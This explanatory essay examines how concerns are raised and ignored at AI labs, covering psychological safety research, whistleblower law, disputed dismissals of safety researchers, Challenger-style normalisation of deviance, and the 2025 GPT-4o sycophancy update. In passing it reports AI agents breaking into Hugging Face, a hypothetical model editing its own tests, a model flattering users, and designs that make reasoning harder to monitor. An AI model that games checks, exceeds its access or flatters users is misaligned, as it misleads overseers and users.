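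Summaries can leave out the most important part of a concern. Suppose an engineer writes that the model's reasoning was missing in 4 of 50 runs, all on the hardest tasks, and that the cause could be either a logging fault or the model itself. Her manager reports a probable logging fault in 8% of runs. The slide for the release meeting lists "logging fault, fix under way". The people deciding on the release never learn that the model might be the cause, even though nobody lied. The lab could avoid this by attaching the engineer's own words to the summary or inviting her to the meeting.

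Someone who raises a doubt needs a reply, even if the lab goes ahead. If a colleague traces the odd result she reported to a logging fault and shows her, she learns which oddities to worry about less next time. If she hears nothing, she won't know whether anyone read her message, and she will probably expect less from the next one.

### What studies of psychological safety have found

Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that members can admit errors, ask questions and disagree without punishment. Most researchers take their definition from Edmondson's *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), a study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Teams whose members felt safer did more learning behaviour, such as asking for feedback and discussing errors, and teams that did more of this performed better. Her analysis suggested that learning behaviour explained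 the link between safety and performance. If so, feeling safe helps a team mainly when it leads members to find out what is going wrong.

*Psychological Safety* (Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues, 2017) pooled 136 samples from many industries. According to Santana and colleagues, that analysis linked psychological safety most strongly to two outcomes, information sharing and learning behaviour. Among the possible causes, support from peers and how much team members depended on one another's work had the strongest links to it. Clear roles and trust in leaders were also associated with it. The link with information sharing matters most for warning signs, although a team can share a lot of information and still leave out an awkward result.

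Research on software teams has found similar results. Santana and colleagues reviewed 28 studies and found links between psychological safety and better software, better teamwork and more satisfied developers. Teams seemed to feel safer when they had more autonomy and more spontaneous contact, which remote work can reduce. *Psychological Safety in Software Engineering Teams* (Manzoor, Akbar and colleagues, 2026) covers 112 studies published up to June 2026 and also reports links with communication and decision-making. The search for that review included broader terms such as "human factors", so the larger count doesn't mean there is four times as much evidence on psychological safety. The review lists workload among the recurring barriers, so a sprint before a launch may make people less likely to raise doubts as well as more tired.

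Most of this evidence comes from one-time surveys. In the 2025 review, 17 of the 28 studies used questionnaires, and none collected data from different groups of respondents, for instance by asking developers about safety and customers about quality. As in the burnout research, a link could therefore come from how people answer, since a developer who likes the job may rate both the team's openness and its code highly. It is also unclear whether feeling safe changes how teams work or the reverse. The review cites one study, Hennel and Rosenkranz (2021), as evidence that people who feel safe take more part in daily team meetings and that such meetings make people feel safer, and both could be true. Edmondson's study is stronger in one respect, because people outside the teams also rated their performance, but good performance may still make a team feel safer.

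A psychologically safe team can still make bad decisions. Its members may speak freely but all wrongly blame strange results on the testing software. Or they may agree that a danger is serious but have no power to delay the release. Openness also produces false alarms, which take time to check. If 40 engineers each raise one doubt a week and each doubt takes two hours to check, the lab needs two people to check them full time.

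Team surveys can also miss fear of people outside the team. A researcher may be comfortable arguing with close colleagues but afraid to contact a director, or to tell an outside tester what those colleagues said.

### Training people to speak up

Several professions train people to challenge their seniors. Medicine, for example, borrowed the two-challenge rule from aviation. Under this rule, someone who sees a danger raises it twice, and takes further action if the answer is still inadequate. In *Teaching Residents the Two-Challenge Rule*, Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009) put trainee anaesthetists through a simulated operation, taught them the rule and then ran a second simulation. The trainees challenged senior doctors more often the second time, though some of the improvement may have come from practice, because they had already done one simulation.

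A randomised experiment reported in *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer et al., 2016) was less encouraging. Practising anaesthetists who had a workshop on speaking up before a simulation did not speak up significantly more than colleagues who had not yet had it. Experienced doctors may have firmer habits than trainees, or the improvement in the earlier study may have come mostly from practice. Neither experiment measured whether real patients were safer.

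For software teams, Santana and colleagues cite work by Christensen and Tell (2022) in which activities that got people discussing subjects they normally left unspoken made them feel safer. Feeling safer may not lead a team to catch more faults. Manzoor and colleagues conclude that evidence is still limited on whether such practices work and whether the effects last.

Training also does little for an engineer who stays silent because objections never change anything. Managers can do more about that by asking for doubts before giving their own view and explaining what they did about each one. Nobody appears to have tested either approach in an AI lab.

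### Agreements not to criticise, and the "Right to Warn"

In 2024, speaking up at OpenAI could cost employees money. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher there, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned because he would not sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. After press coverage, OpenAI backed down, saying it would not take back such shares and releasing most former employees from the promise, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

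Such a promise restricts people after they leave, but it can also affect those who stay. Former employees know how a lab makes decisions and no longer need its approval, so they can tell the public, or a testing institute, things that current staff can't. If former employees have to keep quiet, current staff also lose a source of evidence that others shared their doubts.

After OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and he returned within days, outside investigators examined what had happened. Employees had no confidential way to give those investigators information, according to a Washington Post report cited in Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

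In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they cover illegal acts and many of the risks the employees feared were not yet illegal. They asked labs to give up non-disparagement terms and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body. OpenAI's change of policy had already met part of the first request, and California later wrote part of the second into law.

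### What whistleblower law covers

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) protects certain employees who report a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps create a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control.

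The employee can go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. Labs may not retaliate or use contracts to prevent such reports. Labs with annual revenue above $500 million must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give the person who made a report monthly updates. At least once a quarter, they must share reports and responses with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. Directors should therefore hear about a concern raised through the channel even if the engineer's manager thinks it trivial.

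SB 53 also makes retaliation easier to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such cases. Under SB 53, once an employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to their dismissal, the lab has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

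LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes large gaps in the protection. The law protects reports of catastrophic risk only from employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", and it is unclear whether that means a few specialists or most of the people who work on safety and security. Other employees are still protected when they report breaches of the law, including false statements about a lab's safety measures. Contractors have no protection under SB 53, although labs often hire them to test models. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill, according to a list of amendments by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, although an employee who sues may win more.

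The rules also work poorly for early doubts. An employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous channel, but is protected against retaliation only with "reasonable cause to believe" the danger exists. LawAI notes that someone with an honest but weakly supported concern could use the channel correctly and still have no claim under this part of the law if the lab identified and punished them. An engineer with one strange result and no explanation could easily be in that position, and is also unlikely to know whether the danger would affect 50 people.

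No federal law gives AI employees equivalent protection. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect contractors, current employees and former employees who report security weaknesses or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. Grassley tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both houses in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the new majority's plans for AI as unclear.

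Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports on another federal proposal, a bipartisan plan to replace state safety laws for the most capable models, including California's, with federal rules. It is uncertain whether the plan would affect SB 53's whistleblower provisions, which are part of California's labour code.

### The dismissals of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR, the non-profit that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and Wang had helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to use.

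All three had warned colleagues about new designs that might make it harder to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working on a problem. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that revealed less of this reasoning. OpenAI began a leak inquiry. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, the company suspected the three of leaking information about model designs to an outside safety researcher. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had exchanged disappearing messages with him on Signal. OpenAI dismissed all three about a week later.

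The researchers deny leaking anything. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings about monitoring. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he called the dismissals "pretextual", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

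Wang said OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that Wang had received access for recruiting work and had asked the company to remove it. They said she later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem.

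OpenAI gives a different account. On 9 October, its research leaders said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In the statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they said the breach went beyond what the letter described. They also said the three were not dismissed for raising safety concerns, that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so, and that it forgives good-faith mistakes. The spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

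The public evidence isn't enough to tell which account is right. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, so outsiders don't know which policies it means or what the investigators found. The researchers can describe their own conduct but may not know everything the company considered. Disappearing messages, which Korbak calls a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, make the question harder because a deleted message can't be checked for secrets.

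The researchers also claim that the dismissals have discouraged other staff from speaking up. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues say they are now afraid to talk to outside organisations and to raise safety concerns. This is second-hand evidence from someone in dispute with the company, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI staff about whether they feel able to speak. But people who are afraid to speak are unlikely to say so publicly. OpenAI says its staff debate safety critically every day. According to the researchers' letter, 394 employees signed a petition about the pace of AI development before the dismissals, so at that time many staff did feel able to take a public position.

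A chilling effect could occur whichever account is true. Even if the three did break a clear rule, colleagues who don't know which one may avoid outside contacts that the company would have allowed. The letter therefore asks OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Staff could also be afraid to talk to outsiders but still willing to object in a meeting, so a lab would need to ask about each separately.

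SB 53 may do little to protect employees who take concerns to outside groups such as METR, because it covers only reports to government, managers and certain colleagues. Concerns that an employee also raised inside the company might still qualify. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives have asked Altman to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers.

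### How secrecy can keep knowledge from the people who need it

AI labs have good reasons to keep secrets. A rival could copy a valuable design, and a thief who learned how a lab protects its models could try to get past those protections. Such information is more likely to leak when more people know it. Even SB 53 keeps whistleblowers' reports out of public records, because publishing them might threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident.

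The same restrictions can stop someone from finding out whether a doubt is serious. In the earlier example, the engineer saw that a model's reasoning had disappeared, and a colleague knew about a design change that could explain it. If the lab restricts knowledge of the design to the colleague's team, the engineer doesn't know whom to ask and the colleague doesn't hear about her question. A director who asks both teams for a report may get reassuring reports from both.

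Outside testers have a similar problem. Before METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, Mia Glaese, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak argued that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI eventually allowed a limited inquiry. METR later said that OpenAI had redacted some findings from a separate pilot in which METR's staff worked inside the company.

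Under an agreement Anthropic announced in October 2026, its employees should share information with METR except in listed categories, such as model architectures, that the company considers especially likely to leak. Employees can check the list instead of guessing, so they don't risk their careers by answering an ordinary question. But a model's architecture may determine whether its written reasoning is a reliable guide to what it is doing. Without that information, METR could read all of the reasoning and still not know how far to trust it.

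A lab could deal with this by letting a few people see both the restricted design and the safety evidence, and by giving everyone else a way to send them questions. A tester could then ask whether any recent change might explain missing reasoning and get a yes or no without learning what the change was. The lab would be relying on the judgement of those few people, so they would need to be independent enough of the launch to give an unwelcome answer.

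## How commercial pressure and past success lower standards

Managers can understand a warning and still carry on because no harm followed earlier warnings of the same kind. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of how NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger, the sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the way people gradually accept departures from a safety standard because earlier departures caused no disaster. The detailed evidence comes from spaceflight and aviation. The evidence on AI labs consists of accounts from current and former staff, the companies' replies and a paper that argues by analogy.

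### How an anomaly becomes acceptable

Suppose an AI lab has a rule that a model must never edit the tests that check its own code. In an evaluation, a new model does so in 5 runs out of 1,000. Engineers investigate, blame an unclear instruction and release the model, and no customer complains. The next model does it in 6 runs out of 1,000. The test report now lists this as a known problem, so the engineers note that the rate has hardly changed and release that model too. They are now judging each model against the previous one, although the written rule hasn't changed. If the rate keeps rising by a fifth with each model, ten increases take it from 5 to about 31 in 1,000, even though no single increase looks large.

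The burden of proof has also moved. At first, the engineers had to show that the behaviour was harmless, but now anyone who wants to delay a release over it has to show that it is dangerous. This matters most when the evidence is poor. Suppose tests show only that the chance of serious trouble is between 1% and 10%, and the lab's threshold for pausing is 2%. The lab will wait if a release requires proof that the risk is below 2%, but it will go ahead on the same evidence if a pause requires proof that the risk is above 2%.

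Past success is evidence of safety, but often weaker evidence than people think. Challenger was lost on the shuttle program's 25th flight. If every flight had carried a 4% risk of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been about 38%. That calculation also assumes that each flight resembles the last, whereas AI labs build each new model to do things the previous one couldn't.

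Relaxing a standard can be sensible if the engineers have learned from experience, for example by tracing the edited tests to the unclear instruction, rewriting it and seeing the behaviour stop. But if they know only that no customer complained, they may just have been lucky.

### The O-rings on Challenger

In the space shuttle's booster rockets, two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint between segments against hot gas. The design allowed for no damage to the rings. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), engineers found the first erosion after the second flight, in 1981. In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, they found soot between the rings, which meant gas had got past the primary. On a flight that April, a primary ring failed to seal and gas eroded the backup. NASA then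 imposed a formal constraint on launches, but the manager of the booster project waived it for each flight that followed.

Vaughan found that NASA and its contractor, Morton Thiokol, repeatedly went through the same official steps: they noted a sign of danger, acknowledged that the risk had increased, reviewed the evidence, accepted the risk and launched. She concluded that they followed their own rules, believed their analyses and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives.

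The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, attacked one of those analyses in an appendix to its report. Gas had eroded a ring by a third of its radius. A test suggested that a ring would fail only after losing a full radius, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman pointed out that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. Erosion showed that engineers did not understand the joint, so they had no reason to expect the damage to stop at a third next time. He compared the officials' reasoning to that of a Russian roulette player who feels safer because "we got away with it last time".

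On the evening of 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA by teleconference not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. NASA's booster manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then left the call to confer in private. One told the vice president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the managers reversed the recommendation over their engineers' objections. The Commission concluded that they did so "in order to accommodate a major customer". The vice president testified that they had found themselves trying, and failing, to prove that the motor would not work. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

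The people on the call also compared only the flights on which the rings had been damaged. Those flights ranged from 53°F to 75°F, which made temperature look unimportant. When the Commission added the flights without damage, it found that all four flights at 63°F or below had damaged rings, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 300 chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest. That figure overstates the case somewhat, because the Commission chose its dividing line after seeing the data and after the accident. An AI lab could make the same mistake by studying only the runs in which a model misbehaved, without comparing them with the rest.

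Vaughan and the Commission draw different lessons from the teleconference. The Commission stressed a flawed process in which senior managers never learned of the engineers' objections. Vaughan stressed that NASA's engineering culture required numerical evidence, and the engineers had only weak numerical evidence for their strong worry. Better reporting would address the Commission's complaint, but it would not have helped much if the senior managers had also dismissed any worry that lacked such evidence.

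### Columbia and the Boeing 737 MAX

NASA reorganised its safety work after Challenger and then flew 87 missions without losing a shuttle. On the next mission, in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit Columbia's left wing. Two weeks later, hot gas entered the damaged wing as the shuttle returned to Earth, and all seven crew members died.

The *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2003) records that the shuttle's external tank was never supposed to shed debris, but had shed foam on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable images. Staff had come to treat foam damage as something to repair between flights. Engineers who wanted images of the wing while Columbia was in orbit had to prove that the situation was unsafe, as engineers at Thiokol had. Managers were also working to a fixed February 2004 date for an International Space Station milestone.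 The Board concluded that NASA had not fixed the institutional failures behind Challenger, and it recommended an independent technical authority.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of a US House committee, blames commercial pressure and weak oversight for the two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Boeing was competing with the Airbus A320neo and chose to modify an old design instead of starting again. It wanted to spare airlines the cost of training pilots in simulators, and it promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required such training. Anyone at Boeing who said pilots needed the training was therefore raising an objection that could cost the company a lot of money.

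The aircraft had new software called MCAS that could push its nose down. Boeing made the software more powerful during development but let it rely on a single sensor. According to the House report, a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly. The pilot called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing employees certifying the aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) knew about the test, but the committee found no sign that they had told the agency.

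Boeing still relied partly on past success. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), it cited the record of the same subsystem on a military tanker, the KC-46, as evidence that the subsystem was safe on the MAX, although the two versions differed in important ways. An AI lab would be reasoning similarly if it argued that a safeguard would work on an agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, because it had worked on a chatbot.

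### How a stake in the launch can bias honest people

Thiokol's managers had an obvious reason to please NASA. But a financial stake can affect how people read evidence even when they are trying to be accurate.

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of participants the same documents from a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist demanded $100,000. They randomly assigned one person in each pair to represent the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Both predicted what a judge would award and earned a bonus for accuracy. When participants learned their role before reading the documents, those representing the motorcyclist predicted about $18,600 more than those representing the driver. The gap fell to about $6,900 when they learned their role only after reading, which suggests that much of the bias arose while participants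 were reading.

Most staff at an AI lab know their role before they see the test results. They may own shares whose value depends on the launch, and OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning very large stock market listings. Owning shares doesn't always give staff a reason to favour speed, because they could also lose money if a dangerous release ruined the company. But that loss may seem remote when the gain from a launch is close and likely.

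People also check unwelcome results more thoroughly than welcome ones. In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), Ditto and Lopez had students test their saliva for a made-up enzyme deficiency. Students who got the bad result took longer to accept it and were more likely to repeat the test. Suppose a lab's evaluation catches a real fault 80% of the time. If engineers rerun every failed test once and accept a pass on the second attempt, they catch the fault only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), assuming the two runs are independent. The miss rate rises from 20% to 36%, even though no one has falsified a result.

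Status can have a similar effect. In *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1976), Staw asked business students to divide money between parts of a company. When the part that had been funded first did badly, students who had chosen it themselves gave it more money in the next round than those who had inherited the choice. A research director who has publicly promised that a training method is safe may likewise find it hard to accept evidence that it isn't. Safety researchers can have the opposite bias, since their reputations may grow when they find a danger.

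Belief in a race also makes a pause seem less useful, because a rival might release an equally dangerous model anyway. In the earlier example, a missed danger is 50 times as bad as a needless pause, and the threshold for pausing is about 2%. If engineers think there is an 80% chance that a rival would cause the same harm, only a fifth of that harm depends on their own decision, and the threshold rises to about 9%. If the right figure is 40%, the threshold is only about 3%. An engineer who puts the danger at 5% would therefore carry on using the 80% estimate but pause using the 40% one. Nobody can easily check what a rival would do, so engineers can easily settle on the more convenient estimate.

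Most of these experiments used students and small sums, and nobody has repeated them with AI lab staff. The best evidence from real workplaces concerns deliberate misreporting. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random set of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. False reports that a factory met the limits fell by about 80%, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed payment and checking together, so it can't show which mattered more.

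Asking people to argue against themselves may reduce the unconscious bias. In a later version of the lawsuit experiment, Babcock and colleagues (1997) had participants list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. Only 4% of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of pairs who made no list. An AI lab could ask the team that wants to release a model to write the best case for delaying it.

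### Applying the pattern to AI labs

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI labs already show four conditions that preceded earlier disasters. They draw on Challenger, the 737 MAX and the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, where operators had grown used to handling small faults with unofficial workarounds.

The first condition is production pressure. Safety tests can delay a release, so competition gives labs a reason to treat them as an obstacle, and whoever wants more time has to prove it is needed. The second is false assurance, as when a lab takes good benchmark scores and earlier harmless releases as evidence that the next model is safe. The third is blocked information, which the paper calls structural secrecy. It can occur without deliberate concealment because safety teams, product teams and leaders see different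 information and have different goals. The fourth is weak oversight. Labs write, run and enforce most of their own safety policies, and outsiders struggle to match their expertise. Similarly, Boeing's employees did much of the FAA's work.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. Labs write their own safety policies, which is a matter of public record. Barkett and colleagues cite four works for the claim that the burden of proof has already shifted inside labs, but three of them date from 2014 to 2018 and discuss AI races in general. None of this evidence establishes who had to prove what at a particular release meeting. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they have no "smoking gun", and that safety researchers' departures and changes to safety policies could also come from organisations learning under difficult conditions.

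One proposed way to tell whether a lab is learning or normalising deviance is to check whether its policies change in response to new safety information or loosen in response to competitors' moves. Since April 2025, a clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has let the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The clause ties safety standards to competition, which fits the second pattern. However, OpenAI must also confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. One clause doesn't settle which pattern applies, and nobody seems to have done the full comparison.

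The choice of cases is a bigger problem, because accident inquiries leave out the organisations where production pressure did no harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of organisations have a disaster, and that 90% of those were under heavy production pressure, compared with 80% of the rest. An organisation under heavy pressure would then have about a 2.2% chance of disaster, only slightly above the overall 2%. A review of 33 studies, cited by Barkett and colleagues, found normalisation of deviance in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. This shows that the process is common, but not that it usually ends in disaster.

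Pressure doesn't always lower standards. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes how crews on US aircraft carriers, many of them young and new to the ship, launched and landed jets at a fast pace with few serious accidents. But the researchers chose carriers because they performed well, which creates the opposite bias from studies of failures.

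Staff at AI labs know far more about normalisation of deviance than NASA's staff did in 1985, and several labs employ large safety teams. But falling standards may be harder to notice at an AI lab than at NASA or Boeing. An engineer can measure the erosion of an O-ring, while people may disagree about whether a strange output from a model is an anomaly. NASA and Boeing also had decades of established practice to compare their decisions with. A young industry may have no agreed standard, in which case whatever labs already do becomes the standard and nobody notices a departure.

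### David Robinson and the case for gradual release

In October 2026, David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years and published the essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" in the *Atlantic*. He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

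Robinson mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, the practice of releasing systems, looking for problems and improving safeguards in response. He argued that it "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are getting bigger as models become more capable, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He wanted labs to run more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. He said he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

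He wrote that his colleagues "try to make good choices", in a passage reproduced in Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*. But he said they were so busy sprinting from launch to launch that they seldom had the chance to consider big changes. His account is close to Vaughan's view of NASA, and it suggests that a rushed team may keep an old method simply because nobody has time to question it.

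OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, also listed changes under way, including stronger security in test environments, more work with outside evaluators and better real-time monitoring. The pauses suggest that OpenAI sometimes puts safety before speed. But most of the changes are improvements to safeguards made while the company was dealing with failures, so they don't answer Robinson's complaint that it learns mainly by failing.

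There is a serious case for gradual release. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman argued for "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". Releasing a series of slightly better models gives the public and governments time to adjust, and reveals problems that no laboratory test would find. If a lab kept its models private for years and then released a far more powerful one, any mistakes could be much larger. Altman also wrote that if the balance between the benefits and dangers of release shifted, OpenAI would significantly change its plans.

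Robinson and Altman therefore disagree mainly about when iterative deployment stops working. In WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson tells NPR that it "worked well" for chatbots but that agents acting in the real world need far more rigour. Trial and error is reasonable when failures are small, people notice them quickly and the damage can be repaired. A chatbot's rude answer usually meets those conditions, but an agent breaking into another company's computers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, may not.

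Robinson's comparison with older industries also has limits. Aviation and nuclear power learned many of their safety practices from accidents, and the paper by Barkett and colleagues uses disasters from both. Engineers in those industries usually know what kinds of failure to guard against, while AI researchers are still discovering them. Robinson asks for "something much closer to perfection the first time", which may be impossible for a technology that nobody fully understands, unless labs build it much more slowly.

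Robinson is a well-placed witness because he wrote the safety reports for many launches. But he is one person, and he had already decided to leave. He also acknowledged hiring a public relations firm, though he said the decision to speak was his alone. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on the control of future AI systems, made a similar complaint when he left in 2024, saying that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2025). Two similar accounts more than two years apart are stronger evidence than one, but neither shows what the many people who stayed think.

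### Warnings about security at OpenAI

In November 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI staff had been warning about weak security since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. The article, reprinted by The Indian Express, relies on five people familiar with the matter, who said that employees had taken their concerns to top leaders and the board, and that some came away believing managers cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

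The employees mainly complained that too many people could see too much. OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access could read the details of projects they didn't work on. The repository's size and complexity may have deterred some intruders, but AI agents can now search through it. Years without a known theft from the repository may therefore be weak evidence that it is safe today.

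Three of the people also said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the closed environments, or sandboxes, where researchers test new models. Employees often modified these tools for their own work, and the changes were not always checked for security. These changes resemble the workarounds at Three Mile Island, each of which may have seemed reasonable to the person making it. Reuters did not report that any particular change caused a breach.

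OpenAI disputes that it neglected security. A spokesperson said the company is one of the most targeted organisations in the world, invests heavily in protection and had recently identified risks and acted decisively. The company said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories, that the shared repository does not contain its models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. One source said a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure in August.

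Commercial pressure is only part of the explanation. AI research grew out of universities, and labs have tried to stay open partly to attract researchers and help them share ideas. Restricting access also makes it harder for testers to get the information they need.

Hindsight may have affected some of these accounts. Several former employees said they were not surprised when OpenAI disclosed in October that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room, but people often feel that way afterwards. A 2023 memo by Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, is better evidence because it predates the recent incidents. He warned that China could infiltrate the company, and he shared the memo with some board members later that year, after a hacker had taken details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the hacker reached only message channels open to the whole company. At least one warning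 therefore reached the board, but the memo doesn't show how the board weighed it.

### Why a lab cannot simply add a safety culture

Robinson's call for experts from other industries could help, but hiring them would not be enough. Kroll and colleagues argue that safety depends on how people, incentives, organisations and technology work together. A system can cause an accident even if its model passes every benchmark and its filter works as designed. Safety culture is part of that system, so a lab can't install it like a filter. If a lab hires a nuclear safety engineer but still rewards teams only for launching on time, she may do little more than sign forms.

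The paper recommends senior safety roles, serious self-examination after near-misses, and rewards for "curmudgeons", its term for people who habitually look for faults. It also warns against safety rituals that nobody has shown to reduce risk, though any of its own suggestions could become such a ritual.

Barkett and colleagues propose that labs treat earlier releases as precedent rather than proof, and gather fresh evidence for each more capable model. They also recommend a pre-mortem, in which staff imagine before a release that it has ended in disaster and work out which decisions could have caused it. In the example of the model that edited its own tests, the engineers could have written down before each evaluation what rate of edits would delay the release, and compared that rate with the original rule as well as with the previous model. They could still have accepted 31 edits in 1,000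 runs, but someone would have had to explain why they were no longer following the original rule, which allowed none.

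## Documented decisions at AI labs

OpenAI has publicly explained how it made decisions that went badly in 2025 and 2026, and why it later held back a model. Anthropic has disclosed failures in its own tests, and journalists have added emails and interviews with OpenAI staff. These accounts let outsiders compare what people knew with what they did, instead of judging only by results.

OpenAI's explanations of the GPT-4o release and the Hugging Face breach don't cover employees' working hours, how many people were on duty, how tired they were or what deadlines they faced. Outsiders therefore can't show that exhaustion or stress led a particular person to a particular decision, even where that seems plausible.

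### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how staff tested the update and why they released it.

OpenAI staff had checked the new version of the model in four ways. Automated tests measured skills such as maths and coding. Safety evaluations, which could block a release, mainly tested for ways that malicious users could do harm. Expert testers talked to the model to judge how it behaved. A small number of users also tried it, and OpenAI looked at their ratings and usage.

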